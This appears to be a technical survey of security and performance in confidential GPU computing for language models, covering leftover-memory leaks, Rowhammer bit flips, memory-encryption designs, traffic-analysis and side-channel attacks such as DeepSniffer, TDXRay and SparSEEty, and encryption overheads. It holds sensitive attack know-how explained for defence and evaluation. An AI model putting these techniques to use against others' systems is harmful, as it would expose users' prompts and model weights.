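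An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB of data from local memory each time it ran a kernel, or about 181 MB per question to a language model with 7 billion weights. The attacker needed only an ordinary program on the same GPU that repeatedly ran a kernel to copy out the data left in local memory. An attacker who knew which public model the victim was running could identify the inputs to its last layer, compute that layer and reconstruct the answer in the victim's chat.

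Apple fixed the problem in its M3 and A17 chips but left some older devices exposed. Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD planned an optional mode that would clear local memory between programs and stop them from running at the same time. The problem did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs.

Confidential mode would also limit this kind of leak. It gives the whole GPU to one VM, so a stranger's program can't run next to the victim's. NVIDIA's August 2025 release doesn't support Multi-Process Service in this mode. But a customer who runs several users' programs inside one confidential VM still depends on the GPU to keep them apart.

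### Rowhammer, which changes data without reading it

A Rowhammer attack can flip bits in memory that the attacking program has no permission to access. Access control doesn't prevent this because it relies on memory keeping its contents unless someone writes to it. DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, GDDR and DDR, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips.

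*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight bit flips across the four memory banks tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. A single flip can ruin a model. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In the paper's tests, one such flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to about 0.1%.

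*GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips to corrupt the page tables of a shared GPU. This let an ordinary program read memory that belonged to others, including language-model weights.

The main defence is ECC (error-correcting code), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. On the A6000, ECC was off by default, and turning it on slowed AI workloads by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory. After the disclosure, NVIDIA recommended that customers turn it on. Its data-centre GPUs normally run with ECC on.

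The risk to a confidential H100 or B200 looks smaller. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, which has HBM, but that result covers only the access patterns they tried and doesn't show that HBM is immune. No published attack appears to have produced bit flips on an H100 or B200. An attacker also needs to run code on the same GPU, which confidential mode normally reserves for one customer.

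### Cheaper encryption for accelerator memory

Encrypting GPU memory would protect it against probes, but encryption alone would not stop Rowhammer, because flipping a bit of ciphertext also changes the plaintext. Detecting the change requires an authentication tag, and detecting replayed data also requires a count of writes, as in ShEF's Shield.

A standard design for processors keeps such a count, called a version number, for each 64-byte block. To encrypt 16 bytes of plaintext *P* at address *a*, the hardware computes

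*C* = *P* ⊕ *E*(*a* ‖ *v*)

where *E* is AES encryption, *v* is the version number and ‖ joins the two values into one input. The version changes with each write, so equal data no longer produces equal ciphertext at the same address. The tag covers the ciphertext, the address and the version, so the hardware rejects a block that someone has altered, moved or replaced with an older one.

There are too many version numbers to fit on the chip, but if they are in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old block together with its old version number and tag, and the three will match. Designers solve this with an integrity tree. One level of the tree protects groups of version numbers, the next level protects groups of those groups, and so on up to a single root value that never leaves the chip. Intel's early SGX used such a tree for its small area of encrypted memory.

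For the 70 GB example model, the tree would be very expensive. Suppose each version number and each tag takes 8 bytes, and each node of the tree covers eight nodes below it:

| Extra data | One version per 64-byte block | One version for all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | 8.75 GB | 8 bytes, on the chip |
| Integrity tree | 1.25 GB | None |
| Tags | 8.75 GB | 1.1 GB, with one tag per 512 bytes |
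| **Total** | **18.75 GB** | **1.1 GB** |

With the extra data in the middle column, the model would need 88.75 GB and no longer fit on an 80 GB H100. Reading a block could also require reading its version, its tag and up to about ten levels of the tree. On-chip caches would avoid many of these reads, but a language model reads nearly all its weights for every token, so the extra traffic would still be significant.

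#### Letting the model's schedule keep count

A neural network doesn't need a separate version number for each memory block, because it uses memory predictably. The weights don't change while the model runs, so one version number can cover all of them.

Intermediate results change constantly, but in a known order. If layer 12 writes its results during the model's 500th pass, the hardware can use "pass 500, layer 12" as the version. When layer 13 reads those results, the accelerator can work out which version to expect from its own schedule. If an attacker has put back the results of pass 499, the tag doesn't match. Because the versions aren't stored in outside memory, an attacker can't roll them back, and no tree is needed to protect them.

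Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *MGX*, which also uses larger blocks to match the long runs of data that an accelerator reads. In their simulations, conventional encryption and integrity protection slowed neural networks by 28% on average, and MGX reduced the slowdown to 4%.

The same team built a working version for *GuardNN* (2022), a neural-network accelerator on an FPGA. Encrypting its memory slowed inference by about 3%. That figure covers confidentiality only, so it isn't directly comparable with MGX's 4%. GuardNN also restricts the instructions the accelerator accepts, so a hostile host can't make it output a user's data in plaintext.

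*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), designed for accelerators that share memory with the host processor, keeps the versions in software instead. Trusted software on the host stores one version number for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) and supplies it when the accelerator reads or writes that tensor. A small tree still protects the list of versions, but the much larger model data doesn't need a tree.

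These methods suit chips whose compiler plans every transfer in advance, such as Graphcore's IPU. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose GPU, which runs whatever kernels a customer sends, often with thousands of threads reading and writing in no fixed order. A KV cache is partly predictable, because the model writes each entry once, but serving software constantly frees the cache's pages and reuses them for other conversations. The hardware would need a reliable way to give each reused page a new version.

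Even a GPU with perfect memory encryption would decrypt the weights when it read them into its caches and registers. An attacker with a probe would have to reach inside the processor chip to read the plaintext, but a malicious program running in the same VM could still read it, as could an attacker who exploited a flaw in the GPU's firmware.

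## What does encrypted traffic still reveal?

Encryption hides a message's contents, but not its length, its direction, when it crosses the bus or how many others follow it. AES-GCM adds only a short tag to each message, so the length barely changes. A host that monitors the bounce buffer can record the size, direction and time of every piece of data. Someone with a probe can get much the same information from the packets on the bus. Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from such a record without decrypting anything.

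### A session seen from outside

Suppose an operator watches a confidential VM load the 70 GB example model onto an H100 and answer one question. The times here are invented but realistic:

| When | Direction | What the operator sees | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | To the GPU | About 135,000 pieces of 517 KB | The weights, 70 GB in all |
| 0 s | To the GPU | One copy of about 4 KB | A prompt of about 1,000 tokens |
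| 0.3 s | To the host | One tiny copy | The first token of the answer |
| The next 12 s | To the host | 399 more tiny copies, 30 ms apart | The other 399 tokens |

Asad and Grunseid list all these kinds of transfer among those that cross PCIe in encrypted form on a B200, including the copy that returns each chosen token.

The first row gives the size of the model file but not the number of weights, because 70 GB could be 70 billion one-byte weights or 35 billion two-byte ones. The size may still identify a public model, since anyone can look up its file sizes. A private version fine-tuned on a company's own data would usually be the same size and look the same from outside.

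The other rows show that somebody sent a fairly long prompt and got a 400-token answer, or roughly 300 English words. Traffic from a busy server is harder to interpret because the server handles many conversations in each decode step and returns their tokens together. With 30 conversations, each copy back to the host would hold 120 bytes instead of 4. It would shrink by 4 bytes when one conversation ended, unless the software padded it to a fixed size.

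If the KV cache moves to host memory, the size of the transfer also shows roughly how long the conversation is.

An operator could learn some of this without looking at the bus, because the operator also carries the customer's network traffic. If the server sends its answer word by word, the encrypted packets show when the request arrived and roughly how long the answer was. Bus traffic also reveals the size of the model and activity inside the server, such as cache transfers.

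This example is arithmetic, not an experiment. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, found in May that nobody had systematically studied side channels from a language model's attention patterns or KV cache in trusted execution environments. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how much an observer can infer from the encrypted PCIe traffic of a confidential GPU running a language model.

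### What the H100 leaves readable

The operator can see more than the size and timing of the traffic, because NVIDIA's software leaves some of its bookkeeping data unencrypted. Gu and colleagues dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor and examined the plaintext.

The driver and the GPU System Processor (GSP) exchange encrypted management commands through two queues, one in each direction. But the queue headers, which show the next position to read and write, are in plaintext. Each message also has a plaintext header with its sequence number and the number of slots it fills. A table of 129 addresses gives the location of the table itself, followed by the locations of each queue's header and 63 slots. Because the first entry is the table's own address, the table can be recognised in a large memory.

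The researchers distinguish what they saw from what an attacker might do with it, and the difference is considerable:

| Part of the system | What they observed | What they suggest an attacker might do | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP queues | Headers and address table in plaintext | Identify some commands; reorder, repeat or skip them by changing the queue positions | Encrypt the headers too |
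| Small transfers through the GSP | Large ones take longer | Infer the size of a transfer or the activity behind it | Make every request take the same time, or add random delays |
| SEC2's command queue | Queue and completion signals unprotected | Point the engine at other commands, though it should reject any without a valid signature | Encrypt these fields |
| Memory wiping | Commands readable, completion signals unprotected | See when the VM frees memory; forge the signal that a wipe has finished | Stronger protection, not specified further |

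They don't report carrying out any of the attacks in the third column. They say the slot count reveals the type of some commands "with high accuracy", but give no figure.

The timing result comes from 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of a request outweighed the time spent moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took longer and formed a separate cluster. An observer could therefore tell a large transfer from a small one, but not an 8-byte transfer from a 256-byte one. The researchers timed these transfers with logging inside the VM, whereas a hostile host would have to time the messages in shared memory. These transfers are also mostly the driver's housekeeping, so a slow one reveals little about a user's prompt.

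Gu and colleagues don't estimate the overhead of their fixes. Making all these transfers as slow as the slowest would probably add little, since there were only 4,394 over a VM's lifetime. Encrypting SEC2's completion signals looks harder because that engine can't encrypt, so NVIDIA might have to give the job to another engine.

The plaintext headers could matter more on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid concluded that every kernel launch on a B200 crosses the GSP's command channel. If they are right, and if the headers there are still readable, the host could count the launches in each step, and that count depends on the number of layers. Recording a whole step as a graph would hide most of that pattern.

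### Guessing a network's structure from its traffic

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* that patterns like these can reveal the structure of a neural network. In their attack, which they later named DeepSniffer, the attacker has one physical device, such as a car's computer, and watches both its PCIe bus and the bus between the GPU and its memory chips. The attack uses no data values, unlike the Hermes attack, which read the weights themselves.

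For each kernel, the attacker works out six features. The kernel's running time comes from events on the PCIe bus. The other five come from the memory bus: how much the kernel reads, how much it writes, the ratio between the two, the ratio of its input to its output, and how far back in the sequence its input was produced.

Matching features to layers one kernel at a time misidentified about 30% of the kernels, because a single convolution may run as more than ten kernels, NVIDIA's library has seven ways of doing a convolution, and different layers can look alike. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, where a program can often correct a misrecognized word from the rest of the sentence. The order of layers in a network also follows patterns. For instance, a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution. They trained a small recurrent network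 on sequences from 80% of 8,500 randomly generated models and used the rest to check it.

They measured its mistakes as the number of layers to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the true sequence:

| Network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.017 |
| VGG16 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 |
| NASNet (large) | 0.132 |

The attacker next connects the layers by matching the addresses they write and read, much as in the Hermes attack. The attacker then estimates the layers' dimensions from the volume of data they read and write, and gets the size of the network's input and output from the copies across PCIe. Several sets of dimensions can fit the same traffic, so the attacker ends up with a small set of possible networks, without their weights.

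#### Does the structure help an attacker?

Hu and colleagues tested this with adversarial images, which contain changes too small for a person to notice but make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who can't look inside the victim model can train substitute models, find images that fool those, and hope that they fool the victim as well. The victim here was ResNet-18, and the attacker wanted it to give a particular wrong answer:

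| Substitute models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A mixture of types | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family | 43% |
| Built from the extracted structure | 75.9% |

The paper's main comparison is with the first three rows, where the attacker knows nothing about the victim. An attacker who only guessed that the victim was a ResNet would succeed 43% of the time, so the extracted details account for the rise from 43% to 75.9%.

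The attacker in the experiment also had unusually clean data. Hu and colleagues collected the signals with NVIDIA's profiling tool on a K40, an older data-centre GPU, as a stand-in for snooping on the bus with a probe. Adding 30% random noise to the read and write volumes raised the error rate on their validation networks from 0.08 to 0.16, so the method tolerates some imprecision.

#### What is left of it on a confidential GPU

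Most of these signals are out of reach on an H100:

| Signal | Source | On a confidential H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of copies between host and GPU | PCIe | Still visible |
| Running time of each kernel | PCIe | Partly visible at best, and hidden inside a graph |
| Volume of data each kernel reads and writes | GPU memory bus | Out of reach inside the package |
| Addresses that connect the layers | GPU memory bus | Out of reach inside the package |

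That leaves one of the six features, and perhaps not all of it, so the attack as published would fail. The main reason is that the HBM sits inside the package. Encryption matters less, because Hu and colleagues designed the attack to work on encrypted data.

Cards with GDDR memory may still expose memory addresses. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts the data in its GDDR7 chips, but a memory chip needs an address to find data, so addresses normally stay readable. An attacker who managed to probe the very fast signals that carry them could, in principle, collect everything DeepSniffer used. Nobody appears to have tried this, and Hu and colleagues tested DeepSniffer only on image classifiers.

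### Recent attacks through shared hardware

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 infer what a GPU is doing from contention, the slowdown when two programs compete for the same hardware. Encryption doesn't prevent contention, because encrypted data takes up as much of the hardware's capacity as plaintext.

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put the attacker and the victim on separate GPUs in one server. The attacker's program measures how long its GPU takes to read its own block of host memory. When the victim's GPU writes heavily to host memory, those reads slow down because both GPUs use the same memory controller. The attacker needs no special privileges and sends nothing to the victim.

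The attacker could rank a language model's answers by length almost perfectly by measuring how long the slowdown lasted. The correlation was 0.99, but only when the researchers had set the answer lengths and the attacker's program could separate one request from the next. When some answers ended naturally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The program separated requests in six of nine test runs with the three larger models, and it could not separate requests less than about a second apart.

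The same signal sometimes showed whether the model had refused to answer, because refusals tend to be short. Accuracy reached 95.5% on a very small Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. On a 14-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and the method failed in a third. The method didn't work on Mistral-7B, which answered the forbidden questions at full length.

Song and colleagues did not test confidential mode, but the signal would probably be weaker there. The slowdown depends on how many different pages of host memory the victim's GPU touches, and it levels off at around 24 MiB. Ordinary transfers through a bounce buffer produced no signal, and NVIDIA's encrypted transfers also reuse a small buffer, about 517 KB on the B200. Direct access through TDISP might remove this accidental protection, because the GPU would then write throughout the VM's private memory.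 Even without confidential mode, a standard serving system that moved its KV cache to host memory in short bursts leaked nothing measurable.

NVIDIA's links between GPUs have a similar weakness. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used contention on these links to tell 18 applications apart within one VM. They also found leakage between separate VMs on Google Cloud, which let them identify what a victim was drawing in a 3D graphics program with an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, above 88%. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode avoids this leakage between VMs by giving all the server's GPUs and switches to a single VM. *PAGE404* (2026) uses delays in moving memory pages. In traces from a small Gemma model, it distinguished prompt processing from answer generation and used the duration to estimate length, assuming one request at a time.

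### The host can give away the text itself

The most serious leaks so far come from the host's memory access patterns, not from the bus. Memory encryption hides what a confidential VM reads but not where it reads, and in some programs the location depends on the secret data. One such program is the tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers by looking up pieces of each word in large tables. It normally runs on the host's processor, before anything goes to the GPU.

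In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues acted as a malicious host and recorded which parts of memory an Intel TDX VM accessed as it processed a prompt. They obtained part of the record by using a legitimate function to temporarily block memory pages, so that the VM's next access to a blocked page caused an interruption the host could see. Cache measurements then located accesses to within 64 bytes. From a single recording, they reconstructed prompts with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Encrypting the link to the GPU does not prevent this, because the text has already leaked through the VM's memory accesses.

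*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked a different shortcut. Some serving software saves time by skipping the weights of neurons that a given token doesn't activate, so the weights it reads depend on the text. By watching just 100 neurons in the first layer, the attack recovered both prompts and answers from a TDX VM, with scores above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap on which identical texts score 1. It slowed the victim by 3.7 to 7.2%. The attacker needs a copy of the model's original weights, so the attack can work on a public model with private changes but not on a fully secret model.

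That experiment ran entirely on the host's processor. A GPU that holds the whole model in its protected region wouldn't expose these reads. But if the GPU fetched only the active neurons from host memory, a similar pattern would appear on the bus. With bounce buffers, the operator would see how much the GPU fetched. IDE leaves addresses readable, so the operator might also see which neurons the GPU fetched.

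Intel and AMD both leave this problem to the customer's software. In its notice on *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says programs inside the VM can prevent the attack by following its side-channel guidelines. In its own notice, AMD classes the techniques as already known and out of scope. Few companies that run a language model in a rented confidential VM are likely to have checked their tokenizer against such guidelines.

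### Hiding the pattern

Some defences are already in use. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they would give a spy detailed statistics about another program's work. Reserving each GPU for one VM also helps, and restricting access to precise clocks is another common measure.

These defenses help against particular attacks, but attackers can get around them. Song and colleagues needed only the GPU's ordinary timer, not performance counters. One of the cache measurements in TDXRay works without a precise clock. Intel had also prevented the host from editing a VM's page tables directly, but Hornetz and colleagues got the same information through the function for blocking pages.

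A more thorough defence is to keep the pattern the same whatever the secret is. Oblivious RAM does this for memory by constantly moving data and adding accesses, so that the addresses reveal nothing. Hu and colleagues estimated that it could increase memory traffic to as much as ten times the original amount, which they considered impractical for a GPU. They expected simple dummy reads and writes to help little because their attack worked well despite noise. They considered fake dependencies between layers more promising, but didn't test any.

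The overhead of protecting the tokenizer has fallen quickly. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built on a TDX server with an H100. A standard oblivious RAM made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the first token. Running the tokenizer on the GPU, where the host can't watch, made it 632 times slower. The *OTRO* design relies on the tokenizer's tables never changing. It keeps several shuffled copies and reshuffles one while the others are in use, and the GPU starts on the first part of a prompt while the host tokenizes the rest. For prompts of realistic length, users of most of the models tested waited no longer than with an unprotected tokenizer. The prompt's length stays visible, so the server has to round it up to one of a few standard sizes.

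Song and colleagues tried two defences against their attack. Putting the two customers on different memory controllers cut the slowdown from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. If the server has more than one controller, this needs only careful placement. When the victim kept 256 MiB of memory constantly busy, even a retrained attacker did no better than guessing, but the researchers didn't measure how much this would slow a real service.

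Padding and constant-rate transfer are the obvious defenses on the PCIe link, and their overhead varies widely. Padding every model to 80 GB would hide the size of the 70 GB example but make loading take about a seventh longer at each start. To hide the length of answers, the GPU could send a 4 KB block every 30 milliseconds, whether or not it had any tokens to return. That would use about 137 KB a second, a negligible share of the link's 64 GB a second, but a new token might have to wait up to 30 milliseconds for the next block.

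KV cache transfers are the hardest traffic to hide. Moving a 33 GB cache in half a second takes the full speed of the link. To hide such transfers by sending data at a constant rate, a provider would have to either keep the link full all the time or make users wait much longer for their conversations to reload. The provider could instead keep the cache on the GPU and serve fewer people at once. No one appears to have published a test of padding or constant-rate transfer on a confidential GPU.

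## How much does the encryption slow a model down?

On a well-configured server, NVIDIA's confidential mode slows a language model by a few per cent. With unsuitable serving software, the same GPU can lose more than a third of its speed, and a model that doesn't fit in GPU memory can lose nearly 90%. Little of the slowdown comes from the GPU's own calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a B300 took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode, compared with 7.03 seconds without it.

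The delays come from communication. Encrypting data for the PCIe bus adds time for every byte, and each submission to the GPU takes longer, however little data it carries. On a server with several GPUs, encryption also slows the traffic between them. Workloads differ widely in how much of each kind of communication they do, so no single percentage describes the slowdown for all of them.

Asad and Grunseid published the most detailed measurements, which they made on the B200. Both work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from a low figure, but their comparison is well controlled. They ran each test on the same server with the same disks, model files and GPUs, once in a confidential VM with the GPU's confidential mode on and once in an ordinary VM with it off. They also rebooted between runs, because earlier programs could leave a confidential GPU in a slow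 state. In an early run without a reboot, they measured a 16% loss on a job that actually lost 2%.

### Encrypting bytes over PCIe

The host encrypts in software, so the speed of a processor core limits the speed of the link. On the B200 server, one core could encrypt 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, and large copies to the GPU reached about 10 GB/s. More threads didn't help: four gave the same rate as one, and sixteen cut it to 5.4 GB/s. Small copies are much slower per byte because every copy has fixed costs, including 3 to 6 microseconds to set up the cipher:

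| Size of each copy | Rate in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s |

Elsewhere in the paper, Asad and Grunseid give only 3.5 GB/s for encrypted copies to the GPU, against 51.6 GB/s without encryption. The 70 GB example model would take 1.4 seconds to copy unencrypted, 7 seconds at 10 GB/s and 20 seconds at 3.5 GB/s.

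They don't explain the lower B200 rate, but the most likely reason is a different test program or copy size. According to the table, 3.5 GB/s would be the rate for a copy size somewhere between 64 and 256 KB. Yin and Wang also got two rates from one machine, about 11.5 GB/s with one test program and 5 GB/s with another. A slow processor also lowers the rate. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog measured 3.03 GB/s on an H100 server whose processor they had fixed at 2.1 GHz, where one core could encrypt only 3.36 GB/s. Both B200 figures come from the same server, though, so the processor model can't explain the difference between them. The link can probably sustain 10 GB/s for large copies, but software may not reach that rate, as the lower figure shows.

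The one-core limit applies separately to each CUDA context, the environment that the driver sets up for a program on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid added threads within a single context, where copies run one at a time. Yin and Wang ran several processes, each with its own context, and reached a combined 34 GB/s on a B300, compared with 11 GB/s for one process.

Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit, loaded models faster by spreading the copies over eight contexts prepared in advance. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that takes up 63 GB, loaded in 8.4 seconds this way, compared with 287 seconds using the standard loader in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The encrypted transfer should take under 6 seconds at 11 GB/s, so the standard loader must have spent most of its time on other things. Both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the 34-fold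 slowdown reported in the paper's abstract compares the two loaders and doesn't measure how much encryption slows loading.

Once the weights are on the GPU, the time spent encrypting each byte hardly matters for ordinary text generation, because a token takes up only a few bytes. Encryption used 0.5% of the processor's time when Asad and Grunseid ran vLLM with graphs.

### The delay on each submission

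Even tiny transfers can slow a model down if there are enough of them. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program to measure how long the host takes to submit one kernel. It took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds in both modes, so the extra time comes from submitting the work. On a server with all eight GPUs in one confidential group, a launch took about 31 microseconds, so they treat the roughly 12-microsecond difference as a minimum.

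From this they derive a simple formula for text generation:

extra time per decode step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

The formula suggests that submitting each decode step as a single graph would be an easy remedy. In the synthetic decode loop described earlier, confidential mode lengthened a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the host launched each kernel separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds with a graph.

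The formula is less good at predicting the size of the loss:

| Test | Submissions per step | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic loop, separate launches | 181, from the program's design | 2.2 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Synthetic loop, one graph | 1 | 0.01 ms | 0.09 ms |
| vLLM, partial graphs | About 185, from the measured loss | 2.2 ms | 2.28 ms |

In the first test, the measured loss is about 20 microseconds per launch. Even if the GPU had sat idle during every launch, the step would have taken only 5.3 milliseconds (2.5 milliseconds of calculation plus 181 launches at 15.7 microseconds each), a millisecond less than the measured time. Launches in a full decode step may take longer than isolated ones, but Asad and Grunseid don't discuss the mismatch.

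The vLLM result looks like a much better match, but it can't confirm the formula, because Asad and Grunseid calculated the number of submissions from the slowdown itself. With eight requests at once, Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, so each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. They divided the difference of 2.28 milliseconds by the extra time per submission to get about 185 submissions, then presented the match between 185 submissions and 2.28 milliseconds as confirmation. They say 185 is the number of pieces into which vLLM splits its graph. A number of that size is plausible, since vLLM makes a split at every attention layer, but they report no separate count. Testing the formula as a prediction would require counting the submissions first and then measuring the loss.

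A fixed delay matters less when each step is longer. A delay of 2.28 milliseconds adds about 50% to a 4.5-millisecond step but only 15% to a 15-millisecond one. Servers handling many requests at once have longer steps, so the delay slows them by a smaller percentage.

Yin and Wang, however, ruled out launches as the cause, because launching kernels separately slowed vLLM equally with and without encryption in their tests. On a B300 with 128 requests at once, encryption cut vLLM's speed by 26% on a model with 27 billion weights. In their profile, almost the whole loss came from 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each taking 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. But the patches they wrote to combine those copies, or to reuse the memory for them, barely helped. The copies were probably waiting for other traffic.

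The two accounts may be consistent, because the host can often submit the next kernel while the GPU is still running the last one. In Yin and Wang's test, a step took more than 20 milliseconds, which gave the host plenty of time to do this. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect on an H100, where launches took 1.42 times as long on average, but this hardly affected programs whose kernels ran long enough to cover the delay. Slow launches should therefore have the most effect when the model is small and has few users.

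### Why one GPU can lose a third of its speed

The largest losses on a single GPU come from a shortcut that normally makes serving faster. After each decode step, the host needs a copy of the new tokens to send to users. The GPU has them in memory, so it can start the next step without waiting for the host. SGLang, another widely used serving program, therefore requests the copy and prepares the next step while the transfer runs in the background.

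In confidential mode, the call that requests the copy doesn't return until the transfer has finished. SGLang's scheduler can't continue until then, and the GPU runs out of work. With 64 requests at once, Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. It also drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it was idle more often.

They measured very different losses depending on how the software handled this copy:

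| Model | Software | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Standard SGLang, with overlap | 34 to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Standard SGLang, without overlap | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang | Under 1% |

Nemotron's design makes SGLang turn the overlap off whether or not confidential mode is on, so encryption doesn't cause that loss. The main patch for other models moves the copy to a separate thread, which waits for the transfer while the scheduler continues with the next step. CUDA graphs also remove most of the separate launches.

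Another patch fixes how the software chooses kernels. Serving programs often time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, but confidential mode disables the usual timers because an attacker could use them to spy. The timings become meaningless, so the software may pick a slow version. The patched program reads the GPU's global clock instead.

Each row of the table uses a different model, so these tests don't cleanly isolate the effect of the patches. A model with 72 billion weights takes longer over each step than one with 8 billion, so the same delay would be a smaller share of its time. A more direct comparison, from one test on a single GPU, supports the same conclusion. The patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without encryption. The patched 72-billion-weight model lost more with some combinations of prompt and answer length.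 Across ten combinations, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

vLLM has a similar overlap, and its users can turn it off with one setting. Yin and Wang tried this on a B300 with 128 requests at once:

| | Overlap on | Overlap off |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode off | 4,522 tokens/s | 4,153 tokens/s |
| Confidential mode on | 3,550 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Overlap, the default setting, is faster on an ordinary GPU but slower in confidential mode. Turning it off recovered 57% of the loss. Almost all of the remaining loss is the slowdown that turning off overlap also causes on an ordinary GPU, since the two modes then differ by only about 1%.

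The same setting helped with reloading the KV cache from host memory. In a test with a small model, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and turning the overlap off brought it down to 413. Each request fetched about 1.1 GiB, which takes only a tenth of a second at 11 GB/s, so most of the extra wait came from transfers interfering with each other. Moving less data also helps. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang cut the wait in confidential mode from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds by having vLLM send a block to host memory only after it had appeared at least twice.

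The researchers also wrote a patch that moves vLLM's token copies to a separate thread. With 512 requests at once, it raised the speed from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without encryption. By these figures, the patch recovered about half of the gap and brought the server to 92% of its unencrypted speed, although the abstract describes this as recovering up to 92% of the gap. The researchers lost access to the machine before they could repeat the test.

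### Traffic between GPUs

Software can hide much of the delay from communicating with the host, but a model spread over several GPUs also has to exchange encrypted data over NVLink. The amount of data depends on how the software divides the model. With tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of each layer, and the GPUs have to add up their partial results at every layer. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds whole sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes only to the experts that process it.

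On four B200s, encryption slowed direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%. The rate for adding up partial results fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a drop of 16%, although Asad and Grunseid list it as 10%. Very small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

The effect on a real model was much smaller, because GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion weights and uses 6 billion of them for each token. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 requests at once, encryption slowed it by 1.5% on four GPUs. On eight GPUs, the slowdown was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another, with five runs per mode in each. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of eight, so a company serving this model confidentially would gain little from spreading each copy over more GPUs.

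Short answers are the main exception:

| Length of answer | Loss on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

These are single runs, which vary by about two percentage points, so the last row is compatible with the more careful result of about 3%. The slowdown shrinks as answers get longer because the encrypted link delays the GPUs most while they process the prompt, when they exchange results for all its tokens at once. In each later step they exchange results for only one token per conversation. A long answer has many of these steps, so the prompt delay is a smaller share of the total time. A service that classifies documents with one-word answers would not benefit from this.

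Asad and Grunseid measured no loss on MiniMax with 32,768 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, but the effect of long prompts depends on the set-up. In a separate series with 256-token answers and the overlap off, they split MiniMax's attention layers between two GPUs, and the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers they did not split, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Encryption slows long prompts only slightly if the GPUs don't have to combine their attention results, because the extra calculation then outweighs the extra traffic.

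NVIDIA got broadly similar results on a B300 server with Qwen3.5-397B. It advertises 98% of normal performance, but the table in its announcement shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, with an average of about 4%, and only two of the fourteen results reach 98%. The average loss is still small, and NVIDIA measured it using software that already included the patches for token copies and timers.

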